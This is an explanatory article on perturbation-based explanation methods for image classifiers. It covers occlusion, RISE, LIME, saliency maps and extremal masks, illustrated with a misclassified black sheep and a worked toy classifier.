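# LIME, saliency maps and occlusion, compared with probing a classifier by changing its input

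## What these tools explain and how probing by changed inputs works

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "cow". The network learns the rules that lead from the picture to the numbers from labelled examples, and they are very hard to read off from its weights. Several tools try to partly explain an output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Occlusion covers one patch of the picture after another. RISE covers random patterns of patches and averages the results. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Gradient saliency and class activation maps take their scores from inside the network. A plainer approach is to change the input and see whether the output changes.

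*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) opens with the example of a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, in which the network ResNet50 mistakenly reports a cow. The black sheep may be responsible. We can test this guess by painting grass over the black sheep and running the network again. If the score for "cow" drops sharply, the result is consistent with the guess. If the score stays the same, the guess was wrong or incomplete, and we might test the pasture next. A sharp drop would not show which feature of the black sheep mattered, so the next edit keeps the animal but turns its fleece white. Another edit turns a white sheep black. If that raises the score for "cow", colour is at least part of the cause.

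Input perturbation probing, or probing for short, means changing an input, by hand or by rule, to test a stated guess about the classifier, and observing how the output changes. The logic is much older than neural networks. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) connect removing parts of an input with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

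A good probe often removes a feature from one input and adds it to another. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes a classifier that identified horses in a standard photo collection with suspiciously high precision. Some of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the classifier had learned the tag. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, which shows that it needed the tag in those pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car a horse, which shows that the tag could produce the label with no horse present.

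Much probing in practice is less controlled. The blog AI Weirdness (2018) tested image-labelling systems on sheep in unusual places. Microsoft Azure's labeller tagged sheep in green, treeless landscapes that contained none. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. The post plausibly concludes that these systems rely heavily on the setting. But a photo of a sheep in a kitchen usually also differs from one of a sheep on a hillside in light, distance and pose. Editing the setting in a single photo would have kept these constant. The post also doesn't report how many unusual settings caused no errors.

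### Scores, parts, masks and access

A probe measures the *class score*, the number a classifier gives to one class for one input. The score may be a probability or a *logit*, the raw value before the network converts it to a probability. This choice can change a probe's result. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise the score of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used logits because a fall in the other classes' scores can be enough to raise a probability. In a classifier whose probabilities must sum to one, covering a white sheep could raise the probability of "cow" while leaving the logit for "cow" unchanged.

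An *input part* is the unit that one changes or scores. It can be a pixel, a patch, a word, a table column, or a *superpixel*, which is a connected patch of similar pixels treated as one part. *Removal* means treating a part as absent. A picture has no natural blank, so one has to replace the removed part with a *fill value*, which can be grey, black, blur or noise. For text, the fill value is a blank token.

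No fill value is neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region on a plain canvas can score highly as a balloon, whereas blurring a small region may remove next to nothing, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) argue in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on the meaning of the change to the input. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) add in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that, because the networks are non-linear, a result holds only for the exact parts and change tested. This also applies to probes made by hand. If painting a sheep grey lowers the score, the result strictly concerns only grey paint on that sheep in that photograph.

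A *mask* specifies which parts of the input to keep and which to remove. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ masks. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so if each pixel is a part, trying every mask is infeasible. Occlusion, RISE and LIME differ largely in which masks they try and how they combine the resulting scores. Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods, including these three, into one scheme with three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the measurements as one number per part.

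That number is an *attribution*, meant to measure how much the part contributed to the class score. A *saliency map* is a heat map of an image's attributions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to the input from attribution to training examples and to components inside the network. The distinction matters when a possible explanation involves the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that ResNet50's training data may have held too few black sheep, and editing the photograph cannot test that.

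With *black-box access*, one can only run the classifier on chosen inputs and see its outputs. With *white-box access*, one can also read its activations, weights or gradients. Probing needs only black-box access, though it helps a good deal if the outputs include scores. A label alone changes only when another class gets the highest score, so a large fall in the original class's score can go unnoticed.

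### The other kind of probe

"Probe" has a second, unrelated meaning in neural network research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes probing classifiers as lightweight models, often logistic regressions, that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the small model succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.

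A trained probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and the paper recommends such probes only as a source of hypotheses. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews studies that followed probing with interventions on the activations, with differing results. One found that probes can identify features the network uses, and another found that they do not always do so. In the sheep example, a trained probe might detect "black fleece" in some layer of ResNet50 even if that layer's representation of the fleece has no effect on the output "cow". Recolouring the fleece directly tests whether its colour affects the output, but doesn't show where in the network the effect arises.

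Still, the word "probing" is used inconsistently. Petsiuk and colleagues describe RISE itself as probing a model with masked images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, apply the word to a second network that projects activations back into the image.

### What "classifier-specific" means

These tools are classifier-specific in what they explain, which is one class score of one classifier. The map may change if a different network is trained on the same photographs, or if the same network is asked about "sheep" instead of "cow". For this reason, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explains each class separately.

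LIME, RISE and occlusion need only a classifier's outputs, so they work on a neural network, a random forest or a commercial service behind an interface. Such tools are usually called *model-agnostic*. Gradient saliency computes the slope of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel, so it needs white-box access and a differentiable classifier, one whose score changes smoothly enough for that slope to exist.

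Class activation maps have the strictest requirements. They need a convolutional network in which global average pooling comes immediately before the final layer. This step averages each of the network's internal feature maps over the whole picture. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) took three well-known networks, replaced some of their layers and trained the results further on 1.3 million images. Their maps therefore explain the altered networks rather than the originals.

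| Tool | Access needed | Input part scored | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Black-box | Patch | How far the class score falls when a grey square covers the patch |
| RISE | Black-box | Pixel | Average class score over random masks that keep the pixel visible |
| LIME | Black-box | Superpixel, word or table column | Weight of the part in a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier around this one input |
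| Gradient saliency | White-box, differentiable classifier | Pixel | Size of the slope: how fast the class score changes with a tiny change in the pixel |
| Class activation map | White-box, global average pooling before the final layer | Cell of a coarse grid laid over the picture | The cell's share of the logit; the shares add up to the whole |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, even though the heat maps can look alike. Gradient saliency should give an irrelevant pixel a slope near zero, but RISE gives it roughly the average score of all the masked pictures, which may be well above zero.

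### A toy classifier

With a real classifier nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell a bad explanation from a strange classifier. A toy example gets round this. It has three input parts, a, b and c, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed, and its class score is

f = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab).

The parts a and b could be two dogs in a photograph, either of which is enough for "dog", and c could be a patch of sky. Because of the term −ab, the second dog adds nothing once the first is present. The part c does not appear in the formula. Three parts give eight masks, so a small table can list the classifier's output for every mask.

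| a | b | c | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) observes that two features can be individually irrelevant and jointly critical in neural networks. In our example, a and b are such a pair when both are present. This makes even a simple example difficult to explain, because any tool has to reduce that relationship to one number for a and one for b.

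### What "formal" means

LIME, RISE and class activation maps are "formal" in the sense that they use a fixed procedure to give each part of the input a number. The word doesn't imply that anything has been proved. Two people who run the same tool with the same settings get the same numbers, apart from random sampling, whereas two people who probe by hand may start from different guesses. Fong and Vedaldi complained in 2017 that most saliency methods were heuristics whose pictures had no clear meaning. They proposed treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's output, such as "rotating the picture leaves the output unchanged". Researchers can then count how often the prediction fails to measure the rule's *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the classifier relies on.

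In formal explainable AI, a separate field, "explanation" does mean proof. The field's central concept is the *abductive explanation*, a set of input parts whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other parts take within a stated range. The set is minimal if removing any part breaks the guarantee. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives "sufficient reasons" as another name for minimal abductive explanations.

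In the toy classifier, any score above 0.5 counts as a "yes", and the starting input has all three parts present. The set {a} is a minimal abductive explanation, because the score is 0.9 in all four rows where a is 1. The set {b} is another, and c belongs to neither. Each set guarantees a "yes", but unlike an attribution, it does not show how much each part contributed.

Boumazouza and colleagues note that providing this guarantee through exact verification quickly becomes intractable for realistic networks. Their method, FAME, uses conservative bounds instead, and they report the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. LIME and RISE offer no such guarantee, but they run on full-size photographs.

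### Three different questions

Asking what a classifier relies on can mean asking where the evidence lies in a particular input. Saliency maps are made to show this. The evidence may lie outside the object that the label names. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the road is part of the reason for the label "car", a correct map marks the road, even though it lies outside the box that people would draw around the car. *Localisation* is how well a map fits such a box, and it can be poor even when the map is faithful to the classifier.

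We can also ask whether a named property matters to a classifier, and many properties have no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Keeping or removing superpixels cannot explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. A probe can test whether the tone matters by converting the picture to ordinary colours and reading the score for "retro" again. The black sheep raises the same problem in a milder form. A map may mark the animal correctly without showing whether the colour, the outline or the texture of the fleece counted. Barez and colleagues similarly note that attribution methods in general show which inputs matter but not necessarily how the model processes them.

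The question may instead be what the classifier does across many inputs. The literature calls an answer to this a *global* explanation, and an explanation of one prediction a *local* one. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important overall may be unimportant in a given case, and vice versa. They partly address this by showing the user a varied selection of explained predictions. One edited photograph, like one map, shows only how the classifier handles a single case. To claim that ResNet50 mistakes black sheep for cows, one would have to recolour the sheep in a few hundred photographs by a fixed rule and report how often the score for "cow" rose and by how much.

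## Covering one part of the input at a time

The simplest way to probe an image classifier is to cover part of the picture and run the classifier again. Occlusion repeats this across the whole picture. To test whether their network recognised objects or only the surroundings, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face.

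To make such a map, one chooses the size of the square, its fill value and the *stride*, which is the number of pixels the square moves between runs. The first run uses the unaltered picture and gives the class score f(x). The square then goes into the top left corner, the classifier runs again, and the patch p under the square gets the score

φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered).

A positive φ means that covering the patch lowered the class score, so the patch supported the class. A negative φ means that the patch counted against the class. The square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the changes, plotted by position, form a heat map.

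In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a square of 64 by 64 moved with a stride of 8 fits into (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions along each side. The map therefore needs 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the classifier, plus one for the unaltered picture. A stride of 1 would raise the 441 runs to 161 × 161 = 25,921.

The 441 scores then have to be spread over 50,176 pixels, either by enlarging the 21 by 21 grid or by giving each pixel the average score of the squares that covered it. With averaging, a pixel near the centre gets its score from 64 squares and a corner pixel from only one. Either way the map is blurred, because an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score whenever the squares over it also hide something relevant. Smaller squares give finer maps, but these can be hard to read. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, were surprised to find that removing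 a single pixel had a measurable effect on the network AlexNet. But with such small squares they could make little sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it, and they settled on squares of 10 by 10 pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus also drew a map of the top label at each position of the square. With the dog's face covered and the ball in view, the top label was "tennis ball". Unlike a falling score, this map shows which class took over.

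The choice between probability and logit affects whole maps as well as single probes. In one of Zintgraf and colleagues' pictures, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked alike, since similar features support every kind of elephant. The probability maps differed and showed that the classifier used the ears to tell the three kinds apart.

### Redundant parts and parts that work together

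In the toy classifier, removing a, b or c alone leaves the score at 0.9. Occlusion therefore assigns all three parts an importance of 0, although removing a and b together would lower the score by 0.8. The map for this photograph of two dogs is blank, as it would be for a classifier whose output didn't depend on the picture.

Covert and colleagues warn that features in a correlated group can each score near zero even if the group is important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes φ as a single marginal contribution, the change when one patch is removed from an otherwise complete picture. The scores can be this low because φ leaves out what each patch would contribute with other parts missing.

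The opposite error occurs when two parts matter only together. Suppose a second classifier needs both a and b, say a rider and a horse for the class "horse riding", and has the score g = 0.1 + 0.8ab. Removing either part lowers the score by 0.8, so the two attributions add up to 1.6, twice the drop when both are removed. One can also start with everything removed and add one part at a time.

| Change | Either part is enough (f) | Both parts are needed (g) |
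|---|---|---|
| Remove a from the full input | falls by 0 | falls by 0.8 |
| Remove b from the full input | falls by 0 | falls by 0.8 |
| Remove a and b from the full input | falls by 0.8 | falls by 0.8 |
| Add a to the empty input | rises by 0.8 | rises by 0 |
| Add b to the empty input | rises by 0.8 | rises by 0 |

Adding parts one at a time finds the redundant pair but misses the pair that works together. Covering parts and adding them takes only about twice as many runs and tells the two cases apart here, though it can fail when three or more parts interact. In real photographs, a larger square may hide both dogs if they sit side by side, but not if they stand at opposite edges. Covering two places at a time would hide both dogs even then, but trying every pair of the 441 positions would take 97,020 runs.

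A blank region in an occlusion map is weak evidence that the classifier ignores that region. A high score is better evidence that the classifier uses a region, because the output changed when the square covered it. The cause of that change depends on what the square was filled with.

### What it means to remove a part

Covert and colleagues treat a removal rule as an extension of the classifier to incomplete inputs. The extended classifier must agree with the original when nothing is missing, and its output must not depend on the values of the removed parts. Covering a region with a grey square meets both requirements. Blurring fails the second, because a blurred region still carries information about what was there. A large, smooth object such as a mountain changes little when blurred, so a blur-based map can miss it.

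A constant fill can also leave a region unchanged. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out that a grey region will look unimportant if the fill is grey.

A more serious problem is that pictures with flat squares in them are *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to constrain a network's output for them. Suppose a classifier behaves like our toy classifier on every natural photograph, but its score falls by 0.3 whenever there is a plain grey square in the sky. No natural photograph contains such a square, so this quirk never shows in use. But occlusion gives the sky patch c a score of 0.3, as though the sky were evidence for "dog", when the drop was caused by the grey fill.

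*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested eleven common fills on the network ResNet50V2. As the fill gradually replaced each picture, some fills took the picture much further from ordinary data than others. The paper also ran the network on the fills alone, and some of them produced a high probability for a class, so they add information when they are supposed to remove it.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) work out how much room this leaves for error in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. They compare two classifiers whose scores differ by at most d on realistic inputs. If a filled-in picture is realistic with probability Q, the two scores for it can differ by at most

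dQ + 2B(1 − Q),

where B is the largest size a score can have, which is 1 for probabilities. When every filled-in picture is realistic, Q is 1 and the limit is d. When none is, the limit is 2B, which rules out nothing. Two networks that agree on every real photograph can then have entirely different occlusion maps. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered models so as to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and from the related tool SHAP.

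### Replacing a part with something plausible

One remedy is to replace the patch with something realistic. Zintgraf and colleagues do this in *prediction difference analysis*, which replaces each patch several times with sampled content and averages the resulting probabilities. A crude version takes the samples from the same place in other photographs. In the version they prefer, a statistical model generates each 10-by-10 patch from the 14-by-14 window around it. They used ten samples per patch and gave each pixel the average result from all the patches that contained it.

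They measure the effect as a change in log-odds rather than a drop in probability. A class with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). A patch's score is the base-2 logarithm of the odds before the patch is removed minus the base-2 logarithm of the odds after. If removing the patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is about 3.2. If it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.9, the odds fall from 99 to 9 and the score is about 3.5. Changes near certainty therefore show up clearly, although they would be almost invisible on a map of probability drops.

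Sampling is slow. On a 224-pixel picture with a stride of 1, ten samples for each of 215 × 215 patches require more than 460,000 runs of the classifier, and Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. Sampling also changes what the map means, because a pixel now scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If the surroundings make a patch predictable, the samples look much like the original and the score stays near zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on that patch. In a picture of a saxophone, the cruder version marked easily predictable pixels as important and the preferred version did not. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an improvement. It is one for finding what information a patch adds to the rest of the picture, but less clearly one for finding which pixels the network uses.

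Covert and colleagues prove that averaging over what the missing part could be, given the parts that remain, is the only removal rule consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. A fixed grey fill would be consistent with both only if every picture were plain grey. They also note that the averaging rule can credit parts that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose photographs with visible sky contain dogs more often than others do. A method that removes everything except c will then average over many completions with dogs in them, and c will seem to raise the score for "dog". Methods that remove many parts at once can make this error, but removing one part at a time avoids it, because a and b stay in place and the toy classifier's score doesn't vary with c. Covert and colleagues suggest other removal rules for users who mainly want to know how the model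 computes its output.

Replacements that depend on the visible parts best protect a map from a network's odd behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but they have a weaker guarantee of stability under small changes in the photograph than a fixed fill does. Suppose a classifier's score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Lin and colleagues show that the same limit holds after removal with a fixed fill, but rises to L + 2BM when the replacements depend on the visible parts. Here M measures how quickly the range of plausible replacements shifts as the visible parts change. These are worst-case limits, and actual maps may be steadier.

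Generative models can now fill in covered regions far more convincingly than a statistical model of small patches can. Covert and colleagues cite a study that used a generative model with occlusion, LIME and another method and found improvements on many measures. But *Back to the Baseline* notes that when a diffusion model fills in the region, its influence is hard to separate from the classifier's. If a dog's head is covered, the diffusion model may well generate another head to match the body, and the classifier will still report a dog.

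Another remedy is to train the classifier on pictures with missing parts, so that it learns to treat a blank patch as "unknown". The map would then explain the retrained network and not the one in use, as with class activation maps. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) argues that retraining takes a lot of computation and is impossible for a commercial model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. It also argues that the more elaborate replacements for missing parts are often complex and can introduce artefacts of their own, and it proposes a lightweight correction instead.

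None of these remedies determines which fill to use. In medical imaging, where the apparent absence of something can itself be diagnostic, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that the results of removal tests varied with the fill value, and that there was no clear criterion for choosing a reliable one. The easiest safeguard is probably to repeat the analysis with several fills and trust only the findings that hold for all of them. Fong and Vedaldi did something similar on 5,000 images. They used blur to learn which regions to delete, then deleted simplified versions of those regions with blur, a constant colour and noise. The class scores fell quickly with all three.

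### Searching for sets of parts

Occlusion covers squares chosen in advance. Other methods search for the set of parts that matters most, so they can find combinations such as the two dogs. Fong and Vedaldi define two versions of this search. The *deletion game* looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop sharply, while the *preservation game* looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed.

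The deletion game minimises the class score plus a penalty λ for each part removed. On the toy classifier, removing nothing gives a total of 0.9, removing only a gives 0.9 + λ, and removing a and b gives 0.1 + 2λ. The best choice is therefore to remove the pair that occlusion missed if λ is below 0.4, and to remove nothing if λ is higher. The preservation game keeps a alone or b alone for any λ between 0 and 0.8. The two games give different answers for the same classifier, but both are correct, because either dog is enough evidence for the class and so both must be removed to eliminate it.

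For real photographs, Fong and Vedaldi let each mask value vary between 0 and 1 and improve the mask step by step, following the slope of the class score. This needs white-box access, and the search can get stuck. On the toy classifier, a search that started from the intact input would make no progress, because a slight change to a has no effect while b is fully present. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a circle in the middle of the picture, just large enough to have 99% of the effect of blurring the whole picture.

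The search also tends to find quirks of the network instead of evidence. In one case, the method was supposed to delete a pole but drew sharp, unnatural patterns in the sky, and in another it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Both changed the network's output without removing the object. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by using a coarse mask, penalising ragged shapes and shifting the mask at random by a few pixels during the search, so that the search would not favour patterns that work only in one exact position.

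With these precautions, the search produced a surprising mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce". It covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, which suggested that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi tested this with an ordinary probe. They edited the picture by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. On inspection, the training pictures for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

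The weight λ is still awkward to set, because it trades a class score against an area and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this trade-off by fixing the area. For each area, say 10% of the picture, they look for the smooth mask of exactly that size that preserves the highest class score. The *extremal perturbation* is the smallest such mask that reaches a chosen target, for example the score of the unaltered picture, so finding it also shows that every smaller permitted mask misses the target. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the entire picture.

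The computation doesn't guarantee the smallest mask, as that definition requires. Fong and colleagues tried six areas between 5% and 80% and searched for each mask by gradient descent, which can miss the best one. Running the network confirms that the mask they found reaches the target, but not that every smaller mask fails.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of explanation that requires only black-box access to the classifier's top label. An explanation is a set of pixels that is enough to produce the original label when a fill replaces all the others, and that is no longer enough if any pixel is removed from it. This resembles the abductive explanations of formal explainable AI, but its guarantee is weaker because the label has to hold only for the chosen fill, not for every value the other pixels could take.

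Finding such sets exactly is intractable, so their tool, ReX, finds approximate ones. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on combinations of them. It then cuts up the rectangles that matter in the same way, until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one intact while dividing the other. It repeats this process 20 times from different random cuts and averages the results into a ranking of pixels. It then adds pixels over the fill in that order until the original label returns. The resulting set is sufficient, because the classifier has just produced the label from it, but it may not be minimal. On ImageNet photographs, the sets averaged about 3% of the picture for ResNet50 and 17% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

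Many pictures have several sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues extracted four from one photograph of a starfish. In a picture of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre alone was sufficient, and so was the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one. This is the same redundancy as in the toy classifier, and it means that showing a user only one small set can mislead them about what the network needs. The fill also matters, because if it produces the original label by itself, the definition makes the empty set the explanation. *Back to the Baseline* shows that this is plausible, since ResNet50V2 classified some fills confidently.

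All these methods test a limited number of altered pictures, whereas EVA, by Fel and colleagues, computes bounds that cover infinitely many. It takes the full range of values the pixels can have when changed by at most a small amount ε and passes that range through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower limit for the score of the current class and upper limits for its rivals. If the lower limit is above all the upper limits, no change within ε can alter the label. To score a region, EVA repeats the calculation with that region held at its original values and measures how much less the rivals can gain on the current class. A large reduction means that changes to the region were important for overturning the label.

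EVA needs no fill value, but it doesn't remove anything either. It shows where small changes could threaten the label, and a network might depend on a dog's head without being especially sensitive to slight changes in it. The guarantee applies to the limits but not to the attributions, because each attribution is the difference between two cautious estimates and can be too high or too low. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Fel and colleagues found that tighter limits led to explanations that did better in their tests. For the much larger networks used on ImageNet, they couldn't compute limits through the whole network, so they estimated the range of values at a late layer from random samples and applied the exact method only from there on. They acknowledge that this version gives up the guarantee.

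## RISE: averaging over thousands of random masks

RISE also hides many parts of a picture at once, but it draws its masks at random instead of searching for the best one. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the picture and gives each pixel the average class score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. Unlike occlusion, it often hides both dogs in our toy photograph together.

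### From an average score to a weighted sum of masks

Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as an expected value. Let x be the picture and M a random mask, with M(λ) = 1 if the mask keeps pixel λ and 0 if it removes it. Multiplying every pixel by its mask value gives the masked picture x ⊙ M. The importance of λ is then

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ],

which is the mean class score over the masks that keep λ. Written as a sum over every possible mask m, this becomes

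S(λ) = Σ f(x ⊙ m) · P(M = m | M(λ) = 1).

The conditional probability equals P(M = m, M(λ) = 1) divided by P(M(λ) = 1). The numerator is zero for a mask that hides λ and P(M = m) for a mask that keeps it, so we can write it as m(λ) · P(M = m). The denominator equals E[M(λ)], the average mask value at λ, because M(λ) is always 0 or 1. Substituting both gives

S(λ) = (1 / E[M(λ)]) · Σ f(x ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P(M = m).

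The whole map is therefore a weighted sum of the masks, in which each mask's weight is its probability times the class score it produced. There are far too many masks to add up, so RISE draws N of them at random and computes

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ).

The sum omits the factor P(M = m) because more probable masks already appear more often in the sample. Petsiuk and colleagues explain on their code page that a mask that preserves important parts of the picture gets a higher score, and so has more weight in the sum.

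### How RISE makes its masks

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, RISE starts with a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell with probability p. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, smoothly blending neighbouring cells. Then it cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, which shifts the pattern by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. The resulting masks are patterns of soft-edged blotches, and two masks are rarely identical.

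Keeping or removing each pixel independently would be simpler, but Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against it. Slight changes to many single pixels can have an adversarial effect, swinging the class score without hiding anything a person would notice. There would also be 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, instead of 2 to the power of 49 for the grid, so a good estimate would need more samples. A third problem is that independent masks would nearly always leave between 47% and 53% of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 region visible, so they would speckle the black sheep without hiding it.

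Smooth enlargement dims pixels near the edge of a blotch instead of removing them, so mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Covert and colleagues note that, if one ignores this step, a RISE score is the mean prediction with the pixel included. But in the actual calculation, a copy in which the pixel is half dimmed counts half as much as one in which it is fully visible. The coarse grid limits the detail a map can show, since each cell covers about 32 pixels in each direction.

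Petsiuk and colleagues kept half the cells on average (p = 0.5) and used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose these numbers by trial. An occlusion map with a stride of 8 takes 441 runs, so RISE takes roughly 9 to 18 times as many. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used similar settings, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. It included RISE as a control to test whether methods that read a network's internals are more faithful because of that access.

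### Why an irrelevant part gets a high number

Suppose RISE keeps each part of the toy classifier's input half the time, so that all eight masks are equally likely. The class score is 0.9 for all four masks that keep a, so a gets 0.9. The same is true of b. The four masks that keep c have scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so c gets their mean, 0.7. This is also the mean over all eight masks, because keeping c doesn't change the score.

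RISE thus finds the redundant pair that occlusion missed, but it also gives a high number to a part that the classifier ignores, so only the differences between the numbers are meaningful. Here a and b are 0.2 above the average over all the masks, and c is equal to it.

The average varies widely across real pictures. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, show one RISE map with values from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550. No fixed threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. They propose debiased RISE, which subtracts the mean score when a pixel is hidden from the mean score when it is visible, so an irrelevant pixel gets zero and a pixel that counts against the class gets a negative value.

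The table applies both versions to the toy classifier f and to the second classifier g, which needs both a and b.

| Part | RISE, either part is enough (f) | Debiased, f | RISE, both parts are needed (g) | Debiased, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

By the two definitions, a debiased score is the difference between the RISE score and the mean over all masks, divided by 1 − p. The debiased map therefore ranks the pixels in the same order as the RISE map, but a pixel scores zero when its RISE score equals the mean.

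The table also shows that RISE can't distinguish a pair of substitutes from a pair that works only together, at least when it keeps half the parts. The differences between the parts are the same for f and g. Only the overall level differs, 0.7 against 0.3, and both debiasing and the usual practice of stretching a heat map from its lowest value to its highest remove that difference. Removing parts one at a time and then adding them one at a time, as in the previous section, distinguishes the two cases in a few runs.

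### Noise from the random draw

All these numbers are exact averages. With a random sample of masks, each score has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For c, this error is about 0.085 with 100 masks and 0.014 with 4,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

With 100 masks, the estimated gap between a and c, which should be 0.2, has a standard error of about 0.11. The irrelevant part, c, would score higher than a in roughly one map in thirty. A real grid has 49 cells, many of them irrelevant, so there are many more opportunities for one of them to score high by chance.

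Much of this noise arises because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a part, rather than the actual number. If c stays visible in 55 of 100 masks instead of 50, its score rises by about a tenth for that reason alone. Dividing by the actual number would reduce the standard error for c to about 0.05 with 100 masks and 0.008 with 4,000, without running the classifier any more times.

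Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture vary in size. In some failures they show, the map marks the important features but also highlights irrelevant patches of background, which they attribute partly to using only a sample of the masks.

### What the map of the black sheep shows

In the photograph of the sheep, the RISE map for "cow" is highest over the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the network recognises only the white sheep and confuses the black one with a cow.

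The map supports part of this. On average, "cow" scored higher in copies that left the black sheep visible, so the black sheep is evidence for "cow". But the map doesn't show that colour is the cause, because the masks only dim parts of the picture and never recolour them. It also doesn't show that the network recognises only the white sheep. A low value over the black sheep in the map for "sheep" would mean only that it contributed less than the others, and the network might still recognise it if it stood alone. Running the network once on a crop of the black sheep would test this.

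In such cases, RISE can suggest which part of an image to test first. In another example from the paper, the same network gave a photograph of two birds a score of 39% for "person". The map showed most of the evidence in the bird on the left, which few people would have thought to test first.

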